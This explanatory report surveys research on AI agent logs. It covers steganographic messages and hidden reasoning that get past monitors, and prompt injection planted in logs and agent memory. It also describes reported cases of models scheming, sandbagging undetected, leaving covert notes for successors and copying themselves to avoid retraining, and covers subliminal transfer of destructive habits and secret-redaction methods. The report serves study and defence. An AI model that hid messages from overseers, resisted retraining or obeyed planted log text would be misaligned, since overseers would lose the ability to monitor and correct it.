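*Hidden in Plain Text* (2024), by Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, studied the effect of rewards rather than instructions. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026), by Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, cites it as the demonstration that models can start to pass hidden messages when they are monitored during reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (2025), by Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, examined both prompted and trained models, and how much an explicit method helps a model hide messages.

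*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025), by Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, supplied the prompts and phrases for some later tests. A model receives an everyday question, an encoding rule and a private phrase of one to four words and at most 20 characters. It must answer the question normally and hide the phrase in the answer. Another instance of the same model, which knows the rule, then tries to recover the phrase. According to Schulz and colleagues, leading models could pass messages, but the most they managed in hidden reasoning was tracking a two-valued variable through a few steps.

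The phrases hold less information than their length suggests. The collection contains only 412 distinct phrases, so a reader with the list needs fewer than nine bits to identify one. Twenty random letters, which are more like an API key, carry about 94 bits.

### Separating the writer from the reader

Most of these studies counted a message as delivered if the decoder's answer matched the original phrase. This measure, called end-to-end recovery, combines the performance of two models in one number. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) measured each model separately.

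Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini each wrote 400 texts under each of six encoding rules, for a total of 7,200. Three of the rules convert the phrase into a standard computer encoding, one swaps its letters for others, and two place its letters at the beginnings of sentences. Each model then tried to decode its own texts. It was given the question and the rule, but not the phrase.

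Tailor and colleagues also wrote a program that, unlike the decoder, is given the phrase and checks whether a fixed procedure can reconstruct it from the text, so it can find a message that the decoder missed.

| Model | Phrase recovered by the model itself | Phrase found by the original checks | Phrase found after six more checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.2% | 42.8% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.8% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
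| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.9% | 49.4% | 49.8% |

In 168 texts, the program could reconstruct the phrase although the decoder had failed to. A measure of end-to-end recovery would count these texts as failures, which might suggest that they contained no message.

The original checks looked for the phrase in the form that the rule suggested. Under the rule that turns letters into ones and zeros, for example, they looked for written-out digits. They found none in Gemini's 400 texts, yet Gemini recovered the phrase from 331 of them. After examining some of the texts, the researchers added checks for patterns that the instructions had not specified, in the lengths and first letters of words. These checks found the phrase in another 706 texts, of which Gemini had written 675, Claude 23 and GPT-5.4 mini eight. This moved Gemini from last place to first in the share of texts with a verified message.

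A match shows that the phrase can be reconstructed, but not that the model chose the pattern deliberately. Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, though, because the added checks found no matches in 1,500 texts paired with the wrong phrases.

The instructions asked for a hidden message, so Gemini's patterns are not evidence that it would hide messages unprompted. However, they show that a model can choose a hiding place that the person who wrote the rule had not anticipated. A company that searches its logs for a few known codes could miss such a message.

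### What the decoder contributes

The number of hidden phrases recovered depended heavily on which model did the decoding. Given the same rules and the same 158 texts with a pattern in the word lengths, Gemini recovered 157 phrases, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. Gemini had also written nearly all of these texts.

The models had the most trouble extracting the symbols from the text. For 72 texts by Gemini, Tailor and colleagues told GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 where the pattern was and how to read it. When the models extracted the symbols themselves, GPT-5.4 mini reconstructed the message in 29 cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 25. When they were given the correct symbols, GPT-5.4 mini reconstructed all 72 messages and Claude Haiku 4.5 reconstructed 56. A monitoring model from another developer may therefore miss a message that the agent's own model can read, especially since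 a real monitor wouldn't know where the pattern was or how to read it.

Gemini's own success may have involved some guesswork. Tailor and colleagues edited some of its texts so that the hidden phrase differed by one character, and checked that their procedures could no longer recover the original phrase. Gemini still returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases, the edited phrase in four, and something else in ten. When they replaced the whole phrase, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was clearly reading the text and not just inferring the phrase from the question.

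One likely explanation is that Gemini corrects apparent spelling mistakes. It turned "meeia molds us" back into "media molds us", but when "virtual care here" was changed to "virtual case here", it correctly returned the edited phrase. However, Gemini returned some misspelled phrases unchanged, and the experiment doesn't show when the corrections happen.

If the encoder gets one letter of a familiar phrase wrong, a decoder can often guess the right one, but such corrections would be harmful with passwords. A random API key contains no clues for fixing an error, and a key with one wrong character is useless. Success rates for short English phrases therefore probably overstate how reliably models could pass keys to one another.

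### Reading the earlier success rates again

An end-to-end rate measures a particular pair of models, so it is of little use for judging either one alone. It is unclear from GPT-4's 26% in the test by Motwani and colleagues whether the model mainly had trouble writing the message, reading it or escaping notice. The rate could also have been different with another decoder.

The 168 texts with overlooked messages in Tailor and colleagues' data make up only about 7% of the cases in which the decoder failed. This is a minimum, because the program recognises only certain patterns. It also could not explain 946 of the 4,821 successful recoveries, about one in five, so the remaining failures may include messages in patterns it does not recognise.

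Success also depended heavily on the rule. One rule places a letter at the start of every other sentence, so a 12-letter phrase needs at least 23 sentences. GPT-5.4 mini followed this rule correctly in only 17 of 400 texts, and 337 of its texts were too short. The agent's two-sentence summary of the failed sales report would hold one letter under this rule.

Recovered messages were also not always well hidden. In a separate test with more models, Llama 3.1 8B recovered 9.3% of the messages, but most of these were openly visible in the text. Gemini's word-length patterns were less obvious but produced stilted prose, such as "their huge gains via huge news deals". Tailor and colleagues had a monitoring model rate how suspicious the texts looked, without telling it the phrase or the rule. It rated a text with the word-length pattern as more suspicious than an ordinary answer in about 98% of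 comparisons. For one of the first-letter patterns, the figure was 72%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The questions differed between the two groups, so the pattern may not account for the whole difference.

Models can also learn to hide messages through training instead of a written rule. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes models trained to carry 32-bit secrets in their text. Thirty-two bits is almost enough for plum-Harbor-42, if the receiver knows the password's pattern. The models lost little general ability, with average changes of between −0.8% and −6.4% per benchmark. The researchers tested them with probes, small statistical tests for signs of the hidden task in a model's internal activity. The probes detected every model in the first stage of the experiment, at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. A company that only reads its agent's log can't run such probes,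 because they require access to the model's internal activity.

### Hidden reasoning is harder

Schulz and colleagues compared hidden messages with hidden reasoning under the same conditions. In the message test, a model received a series of values and hid them in an ordinary answer. In the reasoning test, it had to compute the values itself, one from another, and could record its progress only inside the answer. In a third test, the model could reason in an obvious code without disguising it. The researchers switched off the models' normal reasoning text so that the models couldn't use it for these tasks.

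Schulz and colleagues first gave eight leading models instructions and examples. Several could accurately hide values they were given while a monitoring model found little to suspect. Almost none could do the same with values they had to compute. The models usually got the first few of these values right and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models computed the first few steps internally and then wrote down the results, which is only message hiding. The researchers left Claude models out of this test because they often refused to take part.

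Training narrowed the gap but did not close it. With reinforcement learning, the open model Qwen3.6-35B learned to reason in an obvious code almost immediately and to hide given values within about 100 training steps. After 760 steps, its hidden reasoning was still only 69% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then trained six models directly on correct examples. Where models learned hidden reasoning, it took 2.4 to 20 times as many training steps as message hiding, and several combinations of model and task never succeeded. One model almost never succeeded completely for about 9,500 steps, then passed 90% complete success within roughly 900 more. A developer who tested for the ability only occasionally could miss a change this sudden.

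One cover task, the knapsack problem, gave quite different results. The aim is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. The prompt told the model to try many random selections, so it could use its choices to record hidden values without making the answer worse. GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden variable through 24 steps and gave the right final value 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything down. The other eight models failed. However, Qwen3.6-35B reached 100% accuracy in recording a shorter sequence within about 20 training steps.

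To test whether the models used their hidden records or computed the values internally, the researchers changed one recorded value and let the model continue. The two models trained by reinforcement learning on the knapsack task carried the error forward in 84% and 71% of later values, so they were largely relying on their hidden records.

Schulz and colleagues point out that agent transcripts contain many arbitrary choices of this kind, such as variable names. In the sales report example, the agent could choose the names of temporary files or the order of harmless checks. So the general finding that hidden reasoning is hard may be less reassuring for agent logs than for ordinary prose. But the hidden tasks were very simple, and planning a theft would take much more than tracking one variable.

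### Two results that look like hidden reasoning

Zolkowski and colleagues reported a small sign of hidden reasoning. GPT-4.5 had to track a changing direction while answering an unrelated question. Its accuracy was 72.1% without a code and about 75.5% when instructed to record its progress in either of two subtle codes.

Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability because GPT-4.5 was no longer available. Two improved, but the instructions for the codes also explained the task more fully than the comparison prompt did. When the researchers added this explanation to the comparison prompt, one code's advantage disappeared and the other's shrank to about 4 to 5 percentage points in the two models. That gain held up in a larger test, but the texts didn't contain the correct hidden values. The instructions may have helped the models work through the task in order,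 even though the models never used the code.

*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tested 28 models on a simpler task, counting. Each model answered an everyday question while recording a sequence of numbers in the first letters of its sentences. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With four digits to hide, it got 92% of them right and the whole sequence right in 54% of trials. With 16 digits, it got 29% of them right and never got the whole sequence right.

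Counting takes so little computation that this result is closer to message hiding than to hidden reasoning. In 83 further trials with other models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1, no model both solved a hidden mathematics problem and encoded its solution.

### Penalising words in reasoning text

A developer that wants cleaner logs could penalise a model during training whenever its reasoning text contains a forbidden word. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) tested what a model learns from this penalty. They rewarded correct answers, subtracted a penalty for forbidden strings and did not instruct the model to hide anything.

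In a multiplication task, researchers first banned the asterisk, and the model wrote "times" instead. When they banned that and several related words, it switched to a different multiplication sign. When they banned about 70 alternatives, it used a rare character that looks almost like an asterisk. In a task about coin flips, they banned "heads" and "tails", and the model used two unrelated letters.

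Skaf and colleagues then tested whether the model was using these letters to reason. When they began its notes with a fixed letter, which was often wrong, accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to chance. Accuracy stayed at 98% when they added the same opening without a letter. The model was therefore still tracking the coin in its notes, but under different names.

In another task, the model answered questions about stories while the researchers penalised it for writing certain characters' names. It learned to use substitutes such as nicknames, and did the same for names that had never appeared in training. It didn't completely stop using names, because its answers got worse when it came close.

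Only one of three training runs produced the coin-flip result within six hours, even though the researchers had adjusted the training to encourage the model to explore. The monitor only checked for forbidden strings. A person reading the notes would notice the strange letters and could probably work out what they meant. Skaf and colleagues call this steganography because it gets past their monitor, while Schulz and colleagues classify it as reasoning in an open code.

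The results suggest how a penalty for writing passwords might work out, although the experiment didn't test one. The agent in the sales report example could write "the password from the settings file" instead of plum-Harbor-42. This would be an improvement, because the phrase is useless to anyone without the file. A diagnosis is different, because the agent may need to reason about what it means. If the penalty covers only the name of the disease, the agent may learn to use a description or an abbreviation that still reveals the patient's condition. The log would then contain fewer forbidden words, but it would still contain private information that is harder to search for.

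A penalty on reasoning text also does not affect the copies in tool results and commands. Skaf and colleagues advise developers to be careful with such penalties, since a model that learns to hide harmless words might also hide reasoning that overseers need to see.

### What OpenAI reports about GPT-6 Astra

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which OpenAI published with the model in September 2026, reports no evidence that Astra concealed reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning text was less likely to contain evidence of its own misbehaviour. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

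Unlike a coded message, a step that Astra works out internally and never writes down leaves nothing in the log to decode. OpenAI suggests that this risk is largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The experiments by Schulz and colleagues are consistent with this, since their models could usually compute only about three or four steps of a task without notes.

Astra can also control its reasoning text much better than earlier models. It scored 60.9% for this ability, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. Schulz and colleagues list three possible reasons why nobody has observed hidden reasoning in a commercial model: models have poor control over their reasoning text, current training rarely rewards hidden reasoning, and hidden reasoning is hard to learn. Poor control now looks like a weaker barrier than it did a year ago.

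Changes in model design could matter more than any secret code. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which process information repeatedly inside the model before it writes the next token. Several safety experts were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. If other companies take the design further, models might do most of their reasoning without writing it down, and even a complete log would not contain it.

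### Use without a request

The evidence that models can hide short messages on request is strong. Several groups have shown it with different models, and Tailor and colleagues confirmed thousands of such messages with a program that doesn't depend on a decoder's judgement. The evidence that models hide messages without being asked is much weaker.

Motwani and colleagues describe a case with GPT-4 that can be hard to classify. An agent held insider information about companies, had been told several times not to share it, and knew that an overseer was reading its output. It refused to give a user investment advice about specific companies until the user supplied shared knowledge that could serve as a code and that the overseer seemed to lack. The agent then passed on the information in code. Motwani and colleagues say that models can collude without explicit prompts, but here the user wanted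 the answer and had supplied the basis for the code. They present the case as a qualitative example, so it does not show how often this happens.

Karpov found six cases among 644 in which GPT-5.2 said it would not hide a message and then partly did so. This is a reason not to assume that a refusal means no message was hidden, but it is weak evidence of anything more, because the prompt had asked for the code and a few correct letters can appear by chance.

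The best evidence comes from training experiments by Mathew and colleagues and by Skaf and colleagues, in which models developed concealment because the reward favoured it. Skaf and colleagues never prompted their models to conceal anything. These results show that a developer could cause the behaviour by accident, but both teams built situations in which concealment was rewarded. It is unknown how often commercial training creates such situations.

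None of these studies found a commercial agent that hid a message in its audit log on its own initiative. This is somewhat reassuring, especially since hidden reasoning has proved hard for models to learn, but a short hidden message would be easy to miss. Tailor and colleagues could confirm messages in Gemini's texts because they knew which phrase each text was supposed to contain, and their original checks still missed 706 of them. Someone auditing a company's logs would not know the phrase, the rule or whether there was a message at all.

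## Experiments in which another model reads the record

Ordinary text in a log can affect a model that isn't expecting a message, whereas a coded message works only if its reader knows the code. An assistant that sorts through logs may follow an instruction it finds there. A later run of an agent may rely on a note from an earlier one, and a new model may learn behaviors from old traces it is trained on.

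None of the experiments on these effects used a company's own audit logs. Researchers tested log-reading assistants on logs from demonstration software or on logs they had written themselves. The tests of notes were set in fictional companies, and most of the training experiments used lists of numbers. Applying the results to agent traces therefore takes some inference.

### Assistants that read logs

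A model receives its instructions and the log it should analyse as one sequence of tokens. If the log contains a sentence that looks like advice from an engineer, the model may act on it. Outsiders can often get such a sentence into a log, because programs tend to record the input that caused an error. For example, a website's error log may include whatever username someone typed in a failed login.

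Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, used this route to attack agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. Their attack software explores a website's public pages, then sends faulty requests containing a false explanation of the resulting errors and a harmful remedy. The site logs the requests, and the burst of errors sets off an alert. The agent investigates, finds the planted explanation in the logs and may adopt the remedy.

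The planted text might state that the errors come from an incompatible database version and that an older version would fix them. This seems like a useful clue to an agent looking for a diagnosis, and nothing in the text tells the agent to abandon its task. But the older version has a known security flaw, which the attacker can exploit once the agent installs it.

Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials on three demonstration applications: a social network, a shop and a hotel booking system. They tested two kinds of agent, with two OpenAI models and three harmful remedies. The agent chose the attacker's remedy in about 90% of the trials. The rate was 84% with GPT-4.1 and 96% with GPT-4o. In the hotel system, outsiders could get text into the records only through web addresses, which garbled the text, but the attack still succeeded 82% of the time.

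The researchers also tested ten standard texts that tell a model to ignore its instructions, trying each three times in the set-up that was easiest to attack. None of these cruder attacks worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in about half of the attempts.

A person who approves the agent's proposals may not catch a false diagnosis. The agents often added true details they had found in the system, such as the web server's exact version, which made the planted explanation more convincing.

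Pasquini and colleagues propose a defensive filter called AIOpsShield. Before deploying the agent, a company sends a unique marker through every public entry point and notes where it appears in the logs. The filter then replaces whatever appears in those places with a neutral label, such as "User#12", before the agent reads the log. Engineers can still read the original. When the researchers repeated their attacks, the filter blocked all of them. It can fail if the company overlooks an entry point or if a log entry has no regular structure, and it does not stop an attacker who controls one of the agent's tools.

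This filter works because an agent rarely needs a visitor's username to diagnose a fault. A model that reviews another agent's audit log probably couldn't use the filter without losing much of the evidence, because it often has to judge the web pages, emails and files that the monitored agent read.

Later tests show large differences between models. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud computing logs and gave the logs to eight models that had permission to investigate and fix problems, with 160 trials per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command exactly as written, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86% of trials. Telling the models to report their findings without fixing anything cut the rate to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran 30% of the commands.

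Exact copies are only part of the risk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the attack in 72% of trials, but in 19% it ran some other command that Shah classed as dangerous. It ran no such commands when the logs were harmless. Llama 3.3 70B ran dangerous commands in 44% of trials with harmless logs, some of which described repairs engineers had already completed. Agent traces are full of past commands, so a model that treats old commands as suggestions might read the trace of the failed sales report and run the job again with plum-Harbor-42, even without an attacker.

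Commercial filters for planted instructions detected Shah's texts in isolation, but when the texts were inside a log, Microsoft's filter detected one of 32 and Google's detected none.

An assistant that can't run commands can still mislead the person who relies on it. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o mini analyse artificial security logs in which the attacker had added a message to the evidence of an attack. When the message claimed to come from an administrator and said the entry was harmless, the model labelled 68% of the attacks harmless. A blunt order to ignore previous instructions never changed a label, but it succeeded in up to 15% of cases when the model wrote summaries and up to 9% when it recommended a response.

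Summaries were the most vulnerable. A fake end-of-log marker, followed by a harmless verdict, led the model to leave out or play down the attack in 96% of its summaries. Hardly any of these were explicitly labelled "benign", so a program that checked for the label would have missed them. The most effective defence, which restricted the model to preset answers, reduced the average success rate across all attacks and tasks from 27% to 12%, but this attack on summaries still succeeded 38% of the time.

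GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and current models may do much better. But overseers of agents often depend on summaries. In the monitoring system Anthropic described in February 2026, for example, models summarised alerts for a human researcher. An agent, or someone steering it, could write a false verdict into a trace, hoping the summarising model would repeat it. These experiments did not test that case, because the text always came from an outsider and the logs recorded network traffic or software faults.

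### Notes for later runs

Many agents keep a memory between runs. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of attacks on such memories, describes the process in general terms. Let M₍ₜ₋₁₎ be everything in memory after run t − 1, and xₜ the next task. Before the run starts, the software retrieves

cₜ = ρ(M₍ₜ₋₁₎, xₜ)

where ρ is whatever method it uses to find relevant entries. It adds the result, cₜ, to the model's input, and after the run it updates the memory. Text that a tool returns becomes part of the trace, from which it can pass into memory and then into later runs.

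Notes can also lose the conditions attached to them. Suppose the user in the sales report example had allowed the agent to log in with plum-Harbor-42 just once. The agent's memory might later hold only the sentence "To run the report by hand, log in with plum-Harbor-42." *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which memory systems merged old notes. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the merged notes kept a claim but dropped the limits its source had placed on its use. Labelling each stored note with its level of authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

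Attackers can deliberately exploit memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that planted text caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save false memories about their users, which could influence the models' behaviour in later conversations. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that malicious instructions could survive when the software shortened or summarised the memory, or retrieved only the most relevant entries. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving notes more readily helps agents with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities.

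A model may also write notes for its successors to serve its own goals. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes findings from Apollo Research, an outside group that tested an early version of the model. Apollo found instances of the model "leaving hidden notes to future instances of itself" to undermine its developers' intentions. It also found attempts to write self-spreading programs and forge legal documents, but thought none of this was likely to have worked in practice.

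The tests were far from ordinary use. Most told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", and none used typical instructions for a helpful and honest assistant. The early version also obeyed harmful instructions far too readily. Anthropic traced this partly to a training dataset it had left out by mistake, and says the released model very rarely behaves this way. The company believed the released model would do about as well as other models in such scenarios, but had no results from the same tests.

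Apollo Research published those results a month later in *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025). It compares how often the two versions schemed, meaning that they covertly pursued goals their developers did not intend. The released model schemed about half as often as the early one when the instructions gave it no goal or gave it one without emphasis. When the instructions strongly emphasised the goal, the rates did not differ significantly. Both versions regularly left notes for their successors.

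In one example, the model believed it had copied itself over the system that was supposed to replace it at a social media company. It then wrote a policy memo for the "new" model, "which is actually still me", and copied the file to the new model's server. The memo is a plain argument for strict content moderation. It contains no code, and an employee who found it would probably take it for a routine document. The model's reasoning text reveals the intended reader, so a log without that text would not have shown the memo's purpose.

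The example ends there, so it does not show whether a successor would have followed the recommendation. Apollo Research sees the case as evidence that models increasingly understand that they have no lasting memory and can leave notes instead, though it does not consider the case worrying in itself. It also warns that its tests do not cleanly separate what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and that models increasingly notice when a scenario is artificial.

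A model can leave notes for later models without hiding them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 found evidence that its developers were about to retrain it for a Russian military company. It sent a copy of itself to an outside server and wrote a "decision log" for future instances that openly described what it had done and why. Anthropic saw such copying only in a few extreme scenarios.

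### Models trained on old traces

Developers also train models on traces. Cursor, for instance, had permission to train on the traces it stored. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it more likely to produce text like the training examples. This can also change behaviour unrelated to those examples.

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the method and repeats part of the experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard answers that contain anything except numbers. They then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on 10,000 of the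 remaining lists and ask it for its favourite animal. A control student trains on lists from a model that received no such instruction.

The student tends to adopt the teacher's preference. Cloud and colleagues found this effect for harmful tendencies as well as favourite animals. They also found it when the training data was code or reasoning text instead of numbers. In the replication, van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the animal result with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and extended the test to politicians. A student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student.

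Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument, which applies when both models start from the same parameters. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise it, training on the teacher's outputs then moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions. A simplified version needs only two lines. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change d to the shared parameters. For a given input, this changes the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how much each output depends on each parameter. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own parameters change by

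s = η JᵀJd

The overlap between the two changes is

d · s = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never takes the student in the opposite direction from the teacher. This is true whether the input is about owls or numbers. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only a single small step and does not predict how much of a trait the student will acquire. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, whereas many experiments, including the replication, create the teacher's preference with an instruction.

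The trait passes on because training on the teacher's lists of numbers makes the student more like the teacher in general. The teacher just continues the lists without sending a message, and the student has no code for decoding them.

This is also why content filters miss it. No single list mentions an owl. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a teacher's lists from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Any signal may be spread thinly over thousands of examples. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In one family of small models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained, and in another, 5% to 36%.

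Ministral 8B showed almost no effect in the replication, and lists of chess moves transmitted preferences less strongly than numbers did. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it adjusts only a small add-on to the model. In their tests, the effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. One student named wolves in up to 50% of its answers when it had the same instructions as in training, but in only about 13% when it had none.

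Tang and colleagues disagree about LoRA, because they found the effect after training a whole model, although a tiny one with 160 million parameters. They also found that sharing starting parameters between teacher and student helps a great deal but isn't necessary. When both were the same model, 97% of students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, and the median gain was 0.8 points.

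*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models can become more likely to express a trait related to the teacher's, rather than the same trait. A company that tests a new model for the teacher's exact trait might therefore miss the change.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) reports the experiment closest to training on agent traces. The researchers trained a teacher agent, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to delete files and accounts. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as listing directories. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained a student on the rest. They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either delete something or take a milder step.

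The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this increase came from learning to write short plans that commit to an action at once. A student whose teacher had trained on the same tasks and format, but with reversible actions, had a rate of 6.9%. In a further test, the agents could investigate before acting and their commands took effect. The student of the destructive teacher irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 11.2% for the other student and 6.4% for the original model. Results varied widely across three repetitions of the main experiment, with rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%.

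Dang and colleagues had another language model check the filtered plans for any hint of destruction, but this did not help. It removed one plan, and the average rate among the new students was 41.8%. The earlier filter may have contributed to the problem. It removed 39% to 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the comparison teachers' plans, so the selection of surviving tasks may have carried information about the teacher. Checking plans one at a time could not reveal this. The selection cannot be the whole explanation, because with larger models the filter removed little and the students still picked up the habit.

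The plans were much simpler than real traces, averaging about 11 words and containing no tool results. In a more realistic test with longer transcripts, the student showed the unwanted habit in only two of 26 tasks, which could be chance. Still, the effect is strongest when both agents start from the same base model, and this may be the case when a company trains a new agent on its current agent's traces. The company could delete every trace in which the old agent used a password without permission and still end up with a new agent that uses passwords without permission, although nobody has tested this.

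Training data can also be designed to cause harm. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that data can pass safety screening and still misalign a model trained on it. Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both the teacher and student models behave in ambiguous situations, instead of relying on inspection of the training data.

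## Redaction: how it works and how much it misses

To clean the trace of the failed sales report, a redactor would have to find all four copies of the password plum-Harbor-42: in the configuration file, the agent's reasoning text, the command and the error dump.

### Where redaction happens

An agent's own software can redact secrets earliest, before a record leaves the machine. Grafana's *PII and secrets redaction*, from the manual for an agent-monitoring tool, describes how the software replaces credentials in tool calls, tool results and standing instructions before exporting them. Developers have to switch this on. They need a further setting to cover users' messages, so a password that a user pastes into a prompt stays in the record by default.

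A company can also redact in the collector, the service that receives records from many agents. LangWatch's *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces* describes a collector that redacts records before storing them, unless the customer turns this off. Redacting in the collector lets the company apply one set of rules to all its agents, but the agents still send passwords and other secrets to the collector unredacted.

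When a better detection rule becomes available, the only way to remove old secrets is to clean the logs already in storage. But people may have read them by then, and cleaning can't change immutable backups. Some software hides values only when it displays a log, so the original is still available to an investigator with permission and to a thief who copies the stored files, as the attacker did at Cursor.

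### How a redactor finds the password

The most reliable redaction rules match known formats. Many API keys start with a fixed prefix, so a short search pattern finds them with few false alarms. The password plum-Harbor-42 has no such prefix, so these rules miss all four copies of it.

Other rules use the text around the secret. Grafana's software looks for assignments such as "PASSWORD=". If this rule ignores capitalisation, it catches the copies in the configuration file and the error dump. The copy in the command probably survives, because it has a space where the rule requires an equals sign. The copy in the reasoning text probably survives too, because Grafana doesn't apply the rule there, to avoid false alarms.

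| Copy of the password | Known key format | "password=" rule | Search for exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | Missed | Found | Found |
| Reasoning text | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Command | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Error dump | Missed | Found | Found |

The last column shows what a second search can add. Once the redactor finds the password in one field, it can search the rest of the trace for the same characters. This works only if the software processes the trace as a whole, not one field at a time.

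Redactors can also measure how random a string looks. If p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c, the string's entropy per character is

H = −(sum over all characters c of p(c) × log₂ p(c))

Long random keys score high because they use many different characters about equally often. The password plum-Harbor-42 scores 3.5 bits, but the harmless file path report/config.env scores 3.6. Any threshold low enough to catch the password would also flag the path.

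To limit false alarms, LangWatch's software redacts a value after words such as "the admin password is" only if the value's entropy and mix of characters resemble a real credential. This leaves placeholders unredacted, but it could also miss a weak password made of ordinary words.

Personal data needs different methods. In named-entity recognition, a model labels the names, places and organisations in a text. A language model can also judge whether a passage reveals something sensitive. According to Grafana, this method can catch an address written out in ordinary language, but each check requires an extra model call.

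### What replaces the value

The simplest replacement is a marker such as "REDACTED: password", which reveals only that there was a password. But an auditor cannot tell from it whether the agent logged in with the password from the configuration file or with a different one it found elsewhere.

A hash preserves this connection, because the same password always produces the same hash. Nobody can run the calculation backwards, but an attacker can run it forwards on guesses. Suppose a log contains the hash of a nine-digit identifier, such as a US social security number. There are only a billion candidates. At ten million guesses per second, a modest rate for a fast hash function, trying them all takes

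10⁹ ÷ 10⁷ = 100 seconds

One candidate will produce the hash in the log, which reveals the number. Trying all ten billion passwords with the same pattern as plum-Harbor-42 would take about 17 minutes. A random 128-bit key is safe from this attack because there are far too many possible keys to try.

Some systems add a random value, called a salt, before hashing. This stops an attacker from preparing one list of hashes to use on many logs. But if the salt is stored with the log, the attacker can include it in each guess, and a billion candidates are still few enough to try them all.

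A keyed pseudonym adds a secret key to the calculation:

pseudonym = HMAC(key, value)

HMAC is a standard method for combining a key with a hash function. The same password still produces the same pseudonym, but an attacker needs the key to test guesses, so the company has to store it separately from the logs.

Format-preserving encryption turns a nine-digit number into another nine-digit number, so software that expects nine digits still works. Anyone with the key can recover the original. But the method needs a large enough range of possible values. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that they could not reversibly encrypt three-digit credit scores without making them longer.

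### Tests in agent systems

In AgentLeak, El Yagoubi and colleagues tested several defences in scenarios without attackers. With no defence, private data leaked in 48% of final answers and 31% of internal channels, meaning messages between agents and shared memory. A filter on the final answer cut leakage there to 1% but left internal leakage at 31%, because it never processed the internal text. Telling the agents to protect privacy cut leakage to 19% in final answers and 29% in internal channels.

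The researchers then built an interceptor that redacted the internal channels too. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the tasks no longer completed required one agent to pass data to another. In a separate set of 50 scenarios where agents could share no sensitive data, they completed only 35% to 65% of tasks.

A company should not expect to reach 2.4% in its logs, because the test did not cover logs and the interceptor had a list of each scenario's sensitive values. An ordinary redactor has to recognise values it has no record of. Redacting only the logs should not reduce task success, though, because the agents still work with the original data.

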